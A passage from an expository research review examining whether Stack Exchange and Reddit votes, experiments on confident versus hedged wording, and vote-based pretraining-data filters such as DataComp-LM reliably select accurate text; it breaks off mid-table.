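The 250 communities also can't have included all of Stack Overflow, because Burghardt and colleagues had only about five million posts. Ellmann and Schnecke (2018), in *Two Perspectives on Software Documentation Quality in Stack Overflow*, counted more than 19 million on that site alone in May 2014. It is plausible that Burghardt and colleagues' results hold for Stack Overflow too, because they were similar for technical and non-technical sites and when the largest community of each type was left out.

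### Separating influence from merit

An answer with many early votes usually gets many later ones. This could be because voters follow each other, or because the answer is good and each voter notices independently. Ordinary regression can't easily separate these two explanations, because the records contain no direct measure of answer quality. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate them with instrumental variables, a method common in economics.

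They explain it with the example of education and earnings. People who study longer earn more, but some of them might have earned more anyway because they are more able. Economists therefore look for something that affects how long people study and has no other connection with what they earn, such as growing up near a college. Suppose that people who live near one study for half a year longer on average and earn 4% more. If living there affects earnings only through education, then

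effect of one year = 4% / 0.5 = 8%.

Living near a college is the instrument in this example. A valid instrument must influence the supposed cause, must not affect the outcome in any other way, and must not share a hidden cause with the outcome. Researchers can check only the first condition with data and have to argue for the other two.

Dev and colleagues measured the effect of an author's reputation using an instrument, the popularity of the questions that the author had answered before. Two equally able people may earn very different reputations if one happens to answer questions that thousands of people read. The researchers rejected the number of earlier answers because people may write better answers with practice.

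Dev and colleagues used the time between question and answer, and the answer's order of arrival, as instruments for early votes and position, since an early answer has more time to collect votes and rise up the page. They defined the early period as the time a question's answers took to collect a certain share of all their votes, from 5% to 30%, and then measured how each answer did afterwards.

They applied the method to data from September 2017 on three Stack Exchange sites: English, Math, and Super User, which is about computers. In the table below, early votes are the first 5%.

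| Site | Influence on votes | Ordinary regression | Instrumental variables |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | Early votes | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| English | Position | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | Early votes | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Math | Position | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | Early votes | 1.81 | 0.80 |
| Super User | Position | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| Math | Author's gold badges | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Math | Author's silver badges | 0.09 | 0.09 |
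| Math | Author's total score on earlier posts | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Estimates can be compared within a row but not across rows, which use different units. Ordinary regression put the effect of early votes at about twice the new estimate, presumably because good answers attract votes both early and late. It underestimated the effect of position on English and Super User, but hardly at all on Math. Even the lower estimates for early votes are well above zero, so by this method earlier votes influence later voters.

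Burghardt and colleagues had concluded that social influence mattered little on Stack Exchange, apart from the effect of acceptance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because these sites sort answers by score. Answers with more early votes appear higher on the page, so even with a model that includes both votes and position, researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Dev and colleagues designed their method partly to separate the two.

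### How large the reputation effect is

Stack Exchange gives badges for achievements, and gold ones are the rarest. Dev and colleagues report that ordinary regression underestimated their effect by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, and that badges sway voters more than reputation scores do.

But the effect on an individual answer is modest. The estimates are based on logarithms of the counts, so the estimate of 0.18 for the Math site means that an author's first gold badge raises an answer's score from 9 to about 10.3. The effect on the English site was about twice as large.

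The comparison between badges and scores also depends on how large a difference in each we consider. Few users have many gold badges, but a prolific author can easily have a hundred times the total score of an occasional one. By the estimate for Math, that difference would raise an answer's score by nearly 30%, more than the first gold badge does.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of instrument. Dev and colleagues' estimate for gold badges on Math was 0.23 when they used only the views on an author's earlier questions, and 0.15 when they used only the comments on those questions. The reported margins of error were about 0.002, so chance can't explain the gap. Either the effect differs between groups of authors, or some of these instruments are connected with votes in another way. For instance, a person who answered widely read questions may have learned to write for a wide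 audience.

The instruments for early votes and position have a similar weakness. If two people post the same solution, readers may reasonably give the second fewer votes because it adds nothing. The order of arrival would then affect later votes directly, which breaks one of the conditions. Experts may also answer sooner. Dev and colleagues adjusted for this using the answerer's reputation, but acknowledge that reputation doesn't fully measure expertise.

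### When the asker and the voters disagree

Ellmann and Schnecke found that 18.5% of accepted Stack Overflow answers did not have the highest score among the answers to their question. They counted only questions with competing answers. They give the number of such cases as 182,333 in one place and 58,293 in another, so the sample size is unclear, but the percentage is the same in both.

Askers and voters agree in more than four-fifths of cases, but their judgments are not independent. Acceptance brings an answer extra votes, so some of the answers they agree on probably reached the top only because the asker had chosen them. Askers can also see the scores, and Burghardt and colleagues found that askers rely heavily on the order of answers on the page. Askers and voters would probably agree less often if they judged separately.

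Burghardt and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance, which seems to contradict the high agreement between voters and askers. Both figures can be right if the correlation compares answers across different questions. An accepted answer to an obscure question may have a score of 2, while an unaccepted answer to a popular question has a score of 50. A dataset builder who keeps only answers with scores above 10 would drop the accepted answer and keep the unaccepted one, even though voters and askers usually agree within a question.

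Acceptance and score may also reflect different needs. Ellmann and Schnecke found that answers of more than 50 words did better than average with askers, while voters favoured those of more than 75. They suggest that askers want enough information to continue their work, and that voters value extra information for future readers. In 20 cases they read closely, askers often accepted answers with a code example, while voters preferred those that linked to background information.

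Askers who included code in their question accepted an answer with code 82% of the time, compared with 47% for other askers. Askers may prefer answers in the style of their question, or questions with code may simply attract more answers with code.

Acceptance reflects the opinion of the asker, the one person known to have had the problem, who could try the solution in the original setting. The score combines the opinions of people with other software versions and needs, some of whom know the subject better. Both are imperfect measures of correctness. Burghardt and colleagues suspect that score is better because voters rely less than askers on an answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers to a question. They did not test this against answers checked for correctness, and for Java security code, neither signal reliably favoured the secure answers.

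### Could these cues be good guides?

Voters who can't judge an answer directly may do quite well by relying on length, reputation or position. An expert may write more because the subject has exceptions worth mentioning, and may have earned a high reputation by being right. On Naver, annotators were more likely to grade longer answers as good, up to a point. In the Java audit, authors with at least 20,000 points posted secure code more often than others.

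But if people upvote an answer because its author has a gold badge, their votes add little to what a model builder could learn by looking up the badge directly.

The effect of position on accuracy depends on which answers benefit from it. Suppose 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones would pass a score filter on merit alone, which is a lift of 2. Suppose also that position decides the outcome for half of all answers. The table shows three invented cases.

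| Which answers tend to get the good positions | Correct answers passing | Wrong answers passing | Lift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither kind (30% of each pass by position) | 35% | 25% | 1.40 |
| Correct ones (35% pass by position, against 25% of wrong ones) | 37.5% | 22.5% | 1.67 |
| Wrong ones (35% pass by position, against 25% of correct ones) | 32.5% | 27.5% | 1.18 |

If an answer's position has nothing to do with its truth, position makes the score a weaker guide to truth but doesn't favour errors. Position could favour true answers if experts usually answer first, or false ones if careless answers are quicker to write. The records show when each answer arrived, but a researcher would also need to know which answers were true to tell these cases apart.

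The records also don't show which answers a voter read. An answer at the bottom of the page may get no votes because people judged it inferior or because nobody scrolled that far. Earlier research on Reddit that Dev and colleagues cite found that most users don't read the article they vote on, and that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them. A link may therefore have a low score only because few people saw it.

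The effect of confidence is even harder to study from site records. Neither Burghardt and colleagues nor Dev and colleagues measured how certain an answer sounded, so we can't tell from their results whether voters reward a firm tone. Even if they had found that firm answers get more votes, voters might have been responding to knowledge, since experts may write more firmly because they know more. To separate tone from knowledge, a researcher would have to show people a firm and a hedged version of the same answer. To test the effects of position and early votes, the researcher would similarly have to assign them at random.

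## Experiments on how people judge answers

In experiments, several teams changed the order of answers, the displayed votes or the certainty of the wording, and measured what people then chose or believed. Most participants were students or paid online workers, who had less at stake than someone trying to fix a broken program.

### When the worse answer stays on top

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked ten questions with known numerical answers, such as how many dots a picture contained or how many times larger one shape was than another. About 1,800 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each took part in one of three groups. The first group typed in their own guesses. The second chose the better of two answers, which the researchers had generated and ordered at random. The third made the same kind of choice, but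 the researchers falsely told them that the first answer was the most popular.

People chose the first answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it. The order was random, so the first answer was no better than the second on average.

To explain these choices, Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model with two numbers, r and p. A person picks at random with probability r. Otherwise, they take the first answer with probability p, regardless of its quality, and in the remaining cases they pick whichever answer is closer to their own private guess. If the first answer is closer for a share s of people, then

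P(choosing the first answer) = r/2 + (1 − r)[p + (1 − p)s].

The value of s came from the first group's guesses. The best fit to the choices was r = 0.28 and p = 0.05 without the label, and r = 0.08 and p = 0.21 with it. The share of choices that ignored quality, r + (1 − r)p, fell from about 32% without the label to 27% with it. But in a large crowd, random picks split evenly between the two answers and cancel out, while automatic votes for the first answer add up.

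Now suppose that a site ranks the two answers by votes and that the worse one has reached the top. Let s be the share of people whose own guess favours the better answer. From second place, the better answer wins each vote with probability r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s. It can expect to catch up only if this is more than one half, which simplifies to

s > 1 / (2(1 − p)).

With p at 0.21, s has to exceed about 0.63 to guarantee that the better answer ends up on top. If s is 0.6, the better answer gets 67% of the votes while it is first but only 48% while it is second, so whichever answer takes the lead tends to keep it. Without the bias towards the first answer, a large crowd would almost certainly pick the better one. If p reached 0.5, no difference in quality could guarantee that the better answer would win.

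The bias also seems to depend on the question. With the label, p was 0.15 for comparing shapes and lines but 0.36 for counting dots, where people's typical guesses were further from the truth. At 0.36, the better answer needs 78% of people's own guesses to favor it before it can move up from second place. Two groups of questions are only weak evidence, but they suggest that people rely more on apparent popularity when they know less, which would make ranking by votes least reliable on the questions voters know least about.

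In simulations with similar values of r and p, a worse answer that started with a lead usually still led after 20,000 votes if the two answers were close in quality. Burghardt and colleagues propose weighting each vote according to the order of the answers when the voter cast it. In their simulations, this did at least as well as ranking by popularity, and often better once an answer pair had 20 to 50 votes. A dataset builder could reweight old forum votes this way, but would have to reconstruct the page as it stood at each vote and estimate p for that forum.

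The experiment is much simpler than a forum. People had to choose between two answers, and they earned the same whether or not they chose well. The main analysis counted the answer closer to the average guess as "better", though that answer is not always closer to the truth. Results were similar when the researchers used the true values instead.

### Planted votes on a live site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran their experiment on a real website, which MIT News described as a news site similar to Reddit that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly divided 101,281 comments into three groups, giving one an artificial upvote, another an artificial downvote, and the third no artificial vote. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average.

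The next reader of a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. This increase is relative, so if 50 in 1,000 readers would have upvoted an untouched comment, about 66 would upvote one with a planted upvote. By the end of the experiment, comments with a planted upvote had ratings 25% higher on average.

Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some readers followed the downvote while others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out. The researchers also found that planted votes changed both how people voted and how many voted.

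On a question-and-answer site, this asymmetry would make a mistaken early upvote last longer than a mistaken early downvote. It might also help wrong answers recover from deserved downvotes. The experiment can't show whether that happens, because the researchers placed the downvotes at random and did not measure whether the comments were true.

The effect of upvotes also varied by topic. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. IT is the closest of these to Stack Overflow, and readers may follow the crowd less when they can check a technical claim. However, Dev and colleagues estimated a clear effect of early votes on the computing site Super User, perhaps because people read answers differently from news comments.

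### Reddit scores and independent preferences

Scores that reflect herding may still partly reflect what people like. To measure how much, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) built an online game, *GuessTheKarma*. Players saw two images from the same subreddit without their scores, picked the one they preferred, and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. In early 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 choices across 400 pairs of images.

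The majority chose the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The figure was nearly 90% when one image had ranked in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, though the game included few such pairs. Score differences within the top quarter did little to predict the majority's choice. These results are a reason to require a large score gap when training a reward model on pairs of posts.

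Herding on Reddit probably doesn't account for all of the other 32%. Players often disagreed, so chance could have decided the majority on some pairs. They also judged the images months or years after Reddit users had voted.

The study also concerns taste, since a photograph of a cat can't be true or false. The 68% therefore measures how well scores reflect independent preference, not whether people prefer true answers.

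### Certain and hesitant wording

The simplest way to test how confidence affects people's judgment is to change only the phrase that introduces an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an AI system's answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance, but people had almost nothing except the phrase to judge by.

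Readers of a full answer react less strongly. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people factual claims and opinions, and recorded their beliefs on a slider before and after they read an AI response. The researchers prepared hedged, neutral and emphatic versions of each response, all with the same content. A hedged response about the 2016 Olympics, for example, began "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro".

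Neutral responses moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position on average, emphatic ones (with phrases such as "undoubtedly") 13.2 and hedged ones 10.6. Responses with more facts, sources and statistics were more persuasive. Forum answers often just tell the asker what to do, and this neutral tone may already be the most persuasive. But Wu and colleagues' factual responses were always correct, so their experiment didn't test how the same wording affects the persuasiveness of false answers.

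In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI system picked one and reported back. Most participants could not see the board and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. With the original messages, they accepted 79% of correct moves and 78% of wrong ones. When the researchers added an exact description of the piece, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%, while acceptance of correct moves stayed at 79%.

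The researchers then added an expression of doubt to some of these descriptions. One group of participants saw it only on wrong moves. Another saw it wherever the AI's estimate of its uncertainty was high, which included some correct moves.

| Moves that received a hedge | Accepted without the hedge | Accepted with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong, chosen by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
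| Correct, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

People discounted a hedged move whether it was right or wrong. Correct moves lost the most from hedging, but that result comes from only 13 moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether confident wording helps true statements more than false ones. It does suggest that hedges help readers only when they are attached to claims that warrant doubt. On a forum, an expert who warns that a correct solution "may depend on your version" could lose votes to someone who confidently gives a wrong answer.

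Hedging can still help people who use the answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that when an AI system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less likely to rely on it too much and answered medical questions more accurately.

Readers also have some reason to treat hedges as a warning, at least in text from language models. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 24.7% of models' wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of correct ones. Correct answers were therefore about 1.18 times as likely as wrong ones to be unhedged (88.9% compared with 75.3%). That would justify a slight preference for unhedged answers, but not a difference as large as 4% versus 96%.

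### Errors that readers miss in assertive text

It is harder to change the tone of a whole text without changing its content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain when writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Online workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

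| Tone | Workers marked an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts had the most errors, but the workers marked the fewest in them. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive texts, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones. These shares are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 texts of each kind. Tone also may not explain the whole difference, since the cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find.

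A separate group of workers rated overall quality, which is closer to what a voter does. Their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Longer texts also got better ratings, until they became repetitive.

An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found small effects in the same direction. On a seven-point scale, people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions when an AI adviser's certainty was high. Correct advice made them only about 0.14 points more confident than incorrect advice.

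### What people do when they learn of an error

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how trust changes over several conversations. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

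When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which advisers to trust. An adviser with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the adviser with the worse record was no less persuasive. Trust usually started high and fell only when people learned of mistakes.

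This shows that people penalise error, but not whether they penalise it more when the adviser sounded certain. Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy. Poelitz and colleagues describe another experiment in which an AI system's stated confidence affected whether people believed it, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. An overconfident adviser can therefore lose influence if people find out how often the advice was right.

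Forum readers often don't find out that an answer is wrong. Someone who copied the code that accepts any certificate, an example from Chen and colleagues' audit, would see the error disappear and have no reason to distrust the person who posted it.

Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, when guessing would give 50%. Arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. A forum with many experts might therefore reject false answers more reliably than these participants did.

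### Programmers who could test the answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied readers who had the skills and tools to check what they read. The researchers first had ChatGPT answer 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They used the free version of the time, based on GPT-3.5, so this figure can't be assumed to hold for current models. The flawed answers were still a good test of whether programmers notice errors in well-written text.

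Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, each had 20 minutes to compare human and ChatGPT answers to a set of eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The researchers gave both answers the same formatting and did not say who had written which. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They each rated answers to about five questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings.

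Participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons and ChatGPT's in 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. However, ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of those answers would have been wrong even if preference had nothing to do with correctness. With only about 20 such preferences, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The exact counts are unclear, since the reported 34.82% of 56 pairs would be 19.5 pairs.

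Participants noticed some of the errors. On a five-point scale, they rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, so those who chose wrong answers mostly seem to have believed them.

Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, and solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. The study was small, so this is only weak evidence against a link. Four participants said they liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language. One said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

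A comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers helps explain this impression. ChatGPT's answers contained about 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" than the human ones, but no more words of certainty such as "always". They also contained fewer warnings about risks. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that an answer gains more from not expressing doubt than from emphatically claiming certainty.

### From laboratory judgments to votes

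Only the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues measured votes that people cast on a live site for their own reasons. The others required everyone to give a judgment, whereas most forum readers can leave without voting. Real votes may be more accurate than laboratory choices if the people who vote have usually tried the answer, but less accurate if they are mostly people who liked the explanation.

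Forum voters may also trust human authors less than laboratory participants trusted AI systems. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time. Wording may therefore affect people's judgments of AI answers and forum posts by different amounts.

Readers can also catch a confident mistake by looking at comments and competing answers, but most of the experiments on wording showed people one message at a time. Kabir and colleagues did show two answers to each question, and four of their participants said they compared the two answers to find errors.

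None of these teams posted firm and hedged versions of the same answers on a forum and counted the votes. Doing so would mean giving some false answers to people with real problems, which may be why researchers have run their experiments in the laboratory.

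## What filters built on popularity select

A quality filter can extend voters' preferences to billions of pages that nobody voted on. OpenAI built such a filter for its 2020 model GPT-3, and the DataComp-LM research project published another in 2024 that developers still use. Both relied partly on Reddit votes, but they treat ordinary news articles in nearly opposite ways.

### From Reddit links to the GPT-3 filter

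The older filter began with WebText, the Reddit-linked pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. A page qualified if a post linking to it had at least three karma. Reddit automatically gives every new post one point, so two upvotes from other people could be enough to include a whole article.

The original WebText is not public, so researchers study an open copy called OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of the copy's 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The ten largest were nearly all news sites, led by the BBC and the Guardian. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, came ninth with 58,000 documents. Many of the links came from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews. The karma threshold therefore selected what Reddit users wanted to share and argue about, which was mostly mainstream news.

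OpenAI trained a quality filter to find more text for GPT-3 in Common Crawl. It trained the filter to distinguish Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books from a random sample of Common Crawl.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish a reference set, made up of 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of e-books, from 240 million words of Common Crawl. Their version correctly classified 91.7% of the test documents. Only the OpenWebText third of the reference set was chosen by votes, so Wikipedia's editors and book publishers influence what the filter selects at least as much as Reddit's voters do.

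### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues then used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. If the filter favoured accurate text, the first group should have scored higher. They found no significant difference (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets received high scores.

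With so many articles, this is stronger evidence than a non-significant result usually provides. The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the score at which two groups differ most. For samples of this size, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a largest gap of about 1.9 percentage points. If a cut-off let through 50% of the reliable articles, it would let through between 48% and 52% of the unreliable ones, and the lift would be between 0.96 and 1.04. The lift could be further from 1 at a very strict cut-off, since letting through 4% of one group and 2% of the other would give a lift of 2.

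The labels are a bigger weakness. They came from an existing list that rated whole outlets, and nobody checked the claims in each article. The labels therefore don't account for accurate reports, such as football scores, from outlets with poor records, or for mistakes by careful ones. Even a perfect detector of false claims would not fully separate the two groups, though it should still produce a gap of more than two points.

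The test also covered only news articles, most of which share the professional style the filter had learned to favour, so it can't show how the filter would score an advertisement for a miracle cure.

Other results from the same study suggest that the filter responded to topic, length and word choice. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

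The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. The scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience, scored nearly 70 points lower than essays on whether advertisements make products look better than they are. A developer who compared two of these essays by score would therefore mostly be comparing their topics.

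### The DataComp-LM classifier

*DataComp-LM* (2024) set out to compare ways of filtering the same pool of Common Crawl pages. Its best-performing filter combined Reddit answers with synthetic text:

1. The researchers took questions from r/explainlikeimfive (often shortened to ELI5), the subreddit for simple explanations, and paired each with its top-scoring answer. They required at least three comments, a question score of 0 or more, and an answer score of 5 or more. If answers tied, they took the longest.
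2. They added 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, for a total of 200,000 high-quality examples.
3. They took 200,000 random web pages as low-quality examples. These pages had already passed simple rules that remove spam, so many were perfectly readable.
4. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using a program called fastText.
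5. They scored every page in the pool and kept the top 10%.

The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens. The researchers chose the recipe because models trained on its output did best on benchmark tests. No one checks the Reddit answers at any step. A handful of voters can produce a score of 5, and ties go to the longer answer. Xu and colleagues' experts agreed with votes on this subreddit and r/AskHistorians only 62% of the time.

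FastText is fast enough to score billions of pages because it does very little with each one. During training it learns a list of numbers for every word, and in this case also for every pair of neighbouring words. It averages these lists over the page and turns the average into a probability. With only two classes, this amounts to giving each word or pair a single number c, which is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the reference set and negative if it is more typical of the random pages. If c̄ is the average of these numbers over the page, then

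score = 1 / (1 + e^−c̄).

Suppose a 300-word page gives the maximum stay on a Qatari visit visa as six months, which was correct when Mihaylova and colleagues checked it. The page has 299 pairs, so c̄ is an average of 599 numbers. Changing "six" to "nine" makes the page wrong but replaces only one word and two pairs. Even if each of those three numbers rose by 4, c̄ would rise by 12/599, or about 0.02, and a score of 0.500 would become 0.505. The score could just as easily fall, depending on which number word is more common in the reference set. The calculation doesn't compare the claim with any source or with anything else on the page.

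The classifier is still widely used. Nvidia's training corpus, described in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), combines it with a classifier that grades pages by educational level. *GneissWeb* (2025) also uses it, alongside a classifier trained partly on pages that a language model had marked as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried the same reference material as one of two options. Ma, Huang and colleagues still described the DataComp-LM classifier as widely used in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (September 2026). The largest AI companies publish few details of how they filter text for their current models, so public corpora like these are the best evidence of how filtering is done.

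### Why it rejects news and accepts some nonsense

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, trained a classifier using the DataComp-LM recipe and read pages with extreme scores. Many pages that scored 0% were well written, especially those that resembled news, such as one listing companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many pages that scored 100%, including the top-ranked one, were noisy or meaningless. The researchers checked their code and concluded that the classifier did behave this way.

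They suggest that news is common among the random web pages but rare in a reference set of questions and answers, so the classifier learned to treat a news style as a sign of low quality. They also suspect that it learned from the code and mathematics in OpenHermes to reward symbols, meaningful or not. They tested neither explanation and don't report how many pages of each kind they found. They were also promoting a rival filter, so they had a reason to look for failures.

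The explanations are plausible, however, because they follow from how such classifiers work. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier of this type would give each page the score

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web)),

where p(reference) is how likely such a page is in the reference set and p(web) is how likely it is among the random pages. A page therefore scores well if it is more typical of the reference set than of the web, which can happen even if it is rare in both. The figures in this example are invented:

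| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of random pages | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple explanation | 20% | 1% | 0.95 |
| News article | 1% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Text full of brackets and symbols | 2% | 0.05% | 0.98 |

The news article fails, however accurate it is, because the web has so much news. The GPT-3 filter would probably have scored it highly, since that filter's reference set was full of news. Reddit users voted for both sets of examples, but OpenAI collected the articles users linked to, while DataComp-LM collected the answers users wrote. For news, this choice mattered more than the voters' views on the quality of individual pages.

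Rejecting news could make the corpus less accurate if professionally edited articles contain fewer errors than the pages that replace them. Seo and colleagues did not check this.

### Does the filter find good text or remove bad text?

Developers often assume that a filter finds pages like those in its reference set. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues filtered web text at different levels of strictness using several reference sets, one of which combined ELI5 and OpenHermes. They trained small models on the filtered text and measured how well each model predicted the reference set used for its filter. If filtering brought the text closer to the reference set, stricter filtering should have improved these predictions every time.

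With most of the reference sets, including the one with ELI5, light filtering improved the predictions but strict filtering made them worse. The exception was a set of school science questions. The researchers then divided KnowledgePile, another of the reference sets, into tenths by the classifier's scores. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions of the top tenth and sharply worsened those of the bottom tenth. In effect, the filter was discarding the part of its reference set that looked most like the ordinary web.

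They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that resemblance to the reference set matters less than people think. This weakens the case for votes as a guide to truth, because accuracy can be lost between the voting and the filtering. Even if ELI5's voters had chosen only true answers, the classifier would still give the most weight to whatever distinguished those answers from the rest of the web, such as a patient, conversational tone, which a false page could share.

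Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether filter scores behave like a measure of quality. They built sets of text with a known order of quality by shuffling the words in a chosen share of the documents. In general, a model trained on a cleaner set predicted a dirtier set better than a model trained on the dirtier set did. Text ranked by filter score did not show this pattern. The researchers infer that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject. Their classifier, unlike fastText, used summaries of each page's meaning, so the problem isn't limited to programs that count words.

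### Topics and formats

The DataComp-LM filter also changes the mix of topics and formats in a corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages by topic and format and compared the DataComp-LM filter with the one behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The DataComp-LM filter kept many more pages about entertainment and games. It also kept more creative writing and more comment sections, which can include many comments that nobody upvoted, even though the filter was trained on upvoted ones.

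The two filters do more than select a mix of topics and formats. Pages chosen at random in the same proportions made worse training text than the filtered pages, so both filters also distinguish between pages with the same topic and format. They may prefer more accurate pages within a topic, but a preference for clearer writing or fewer advertisements would explain the result just as well.

Ma and colleagues report that the DataComp-LM filter keeps too little text about code. They inferred this by training small models on different selections of web pages and measuring how well the models predicted code. Models trained on the filtered pages had an error of 2.67 bits per byte, compared with 2.56 for a selection designed for variety and 2.73 for a random selection. Since the filtered pages still did somewhat better than random ones, the result is more consistent with a filter that misses many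 useful programming pages than with one that systematically removes them.

### Ratings from a language model

FineWeb-Edu selects pages using a language model's ratings instead of votes. Its developers had Meta's Llama 3 rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings, because running the large one on every page would cost too much. A page usually needs a score of at least 3 to be included. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the filter strongly favours pages on education, history, culture and politics, and reduces the share on business, law, entertainment and travel.

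Judging pages by educational value gives very different results from judging them by resemblance to popular answers. *Nemotron-CC* compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers rated highly in one snapshot of Common Crawl. Only 368 of the top 1,000 web domains were common to both. The paper gives this as a reason to combine the classifiers, since each finds good pages that the other misses. The combination may also admit false pages that only one of them overrates.

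Unlike fastText, a large language model has some chance of recognising a false claim, but developers have mostly used these models to judge other qualities. *DataComp-LM* tested a filter that showed each page to a model from the French company Mistral and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the page's score. The criteria were whether the page was well structured, offered "insights, useful facts or relevant information", taught useful tasks, and was free from harmful content. These come close to factual soundness, but none requires the facts to be true, so a fluent page with the wrong visa limit could meet them all.

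Style can also raise a page's educational score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two that Nvidia developed for Nemotron-CC.

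| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|
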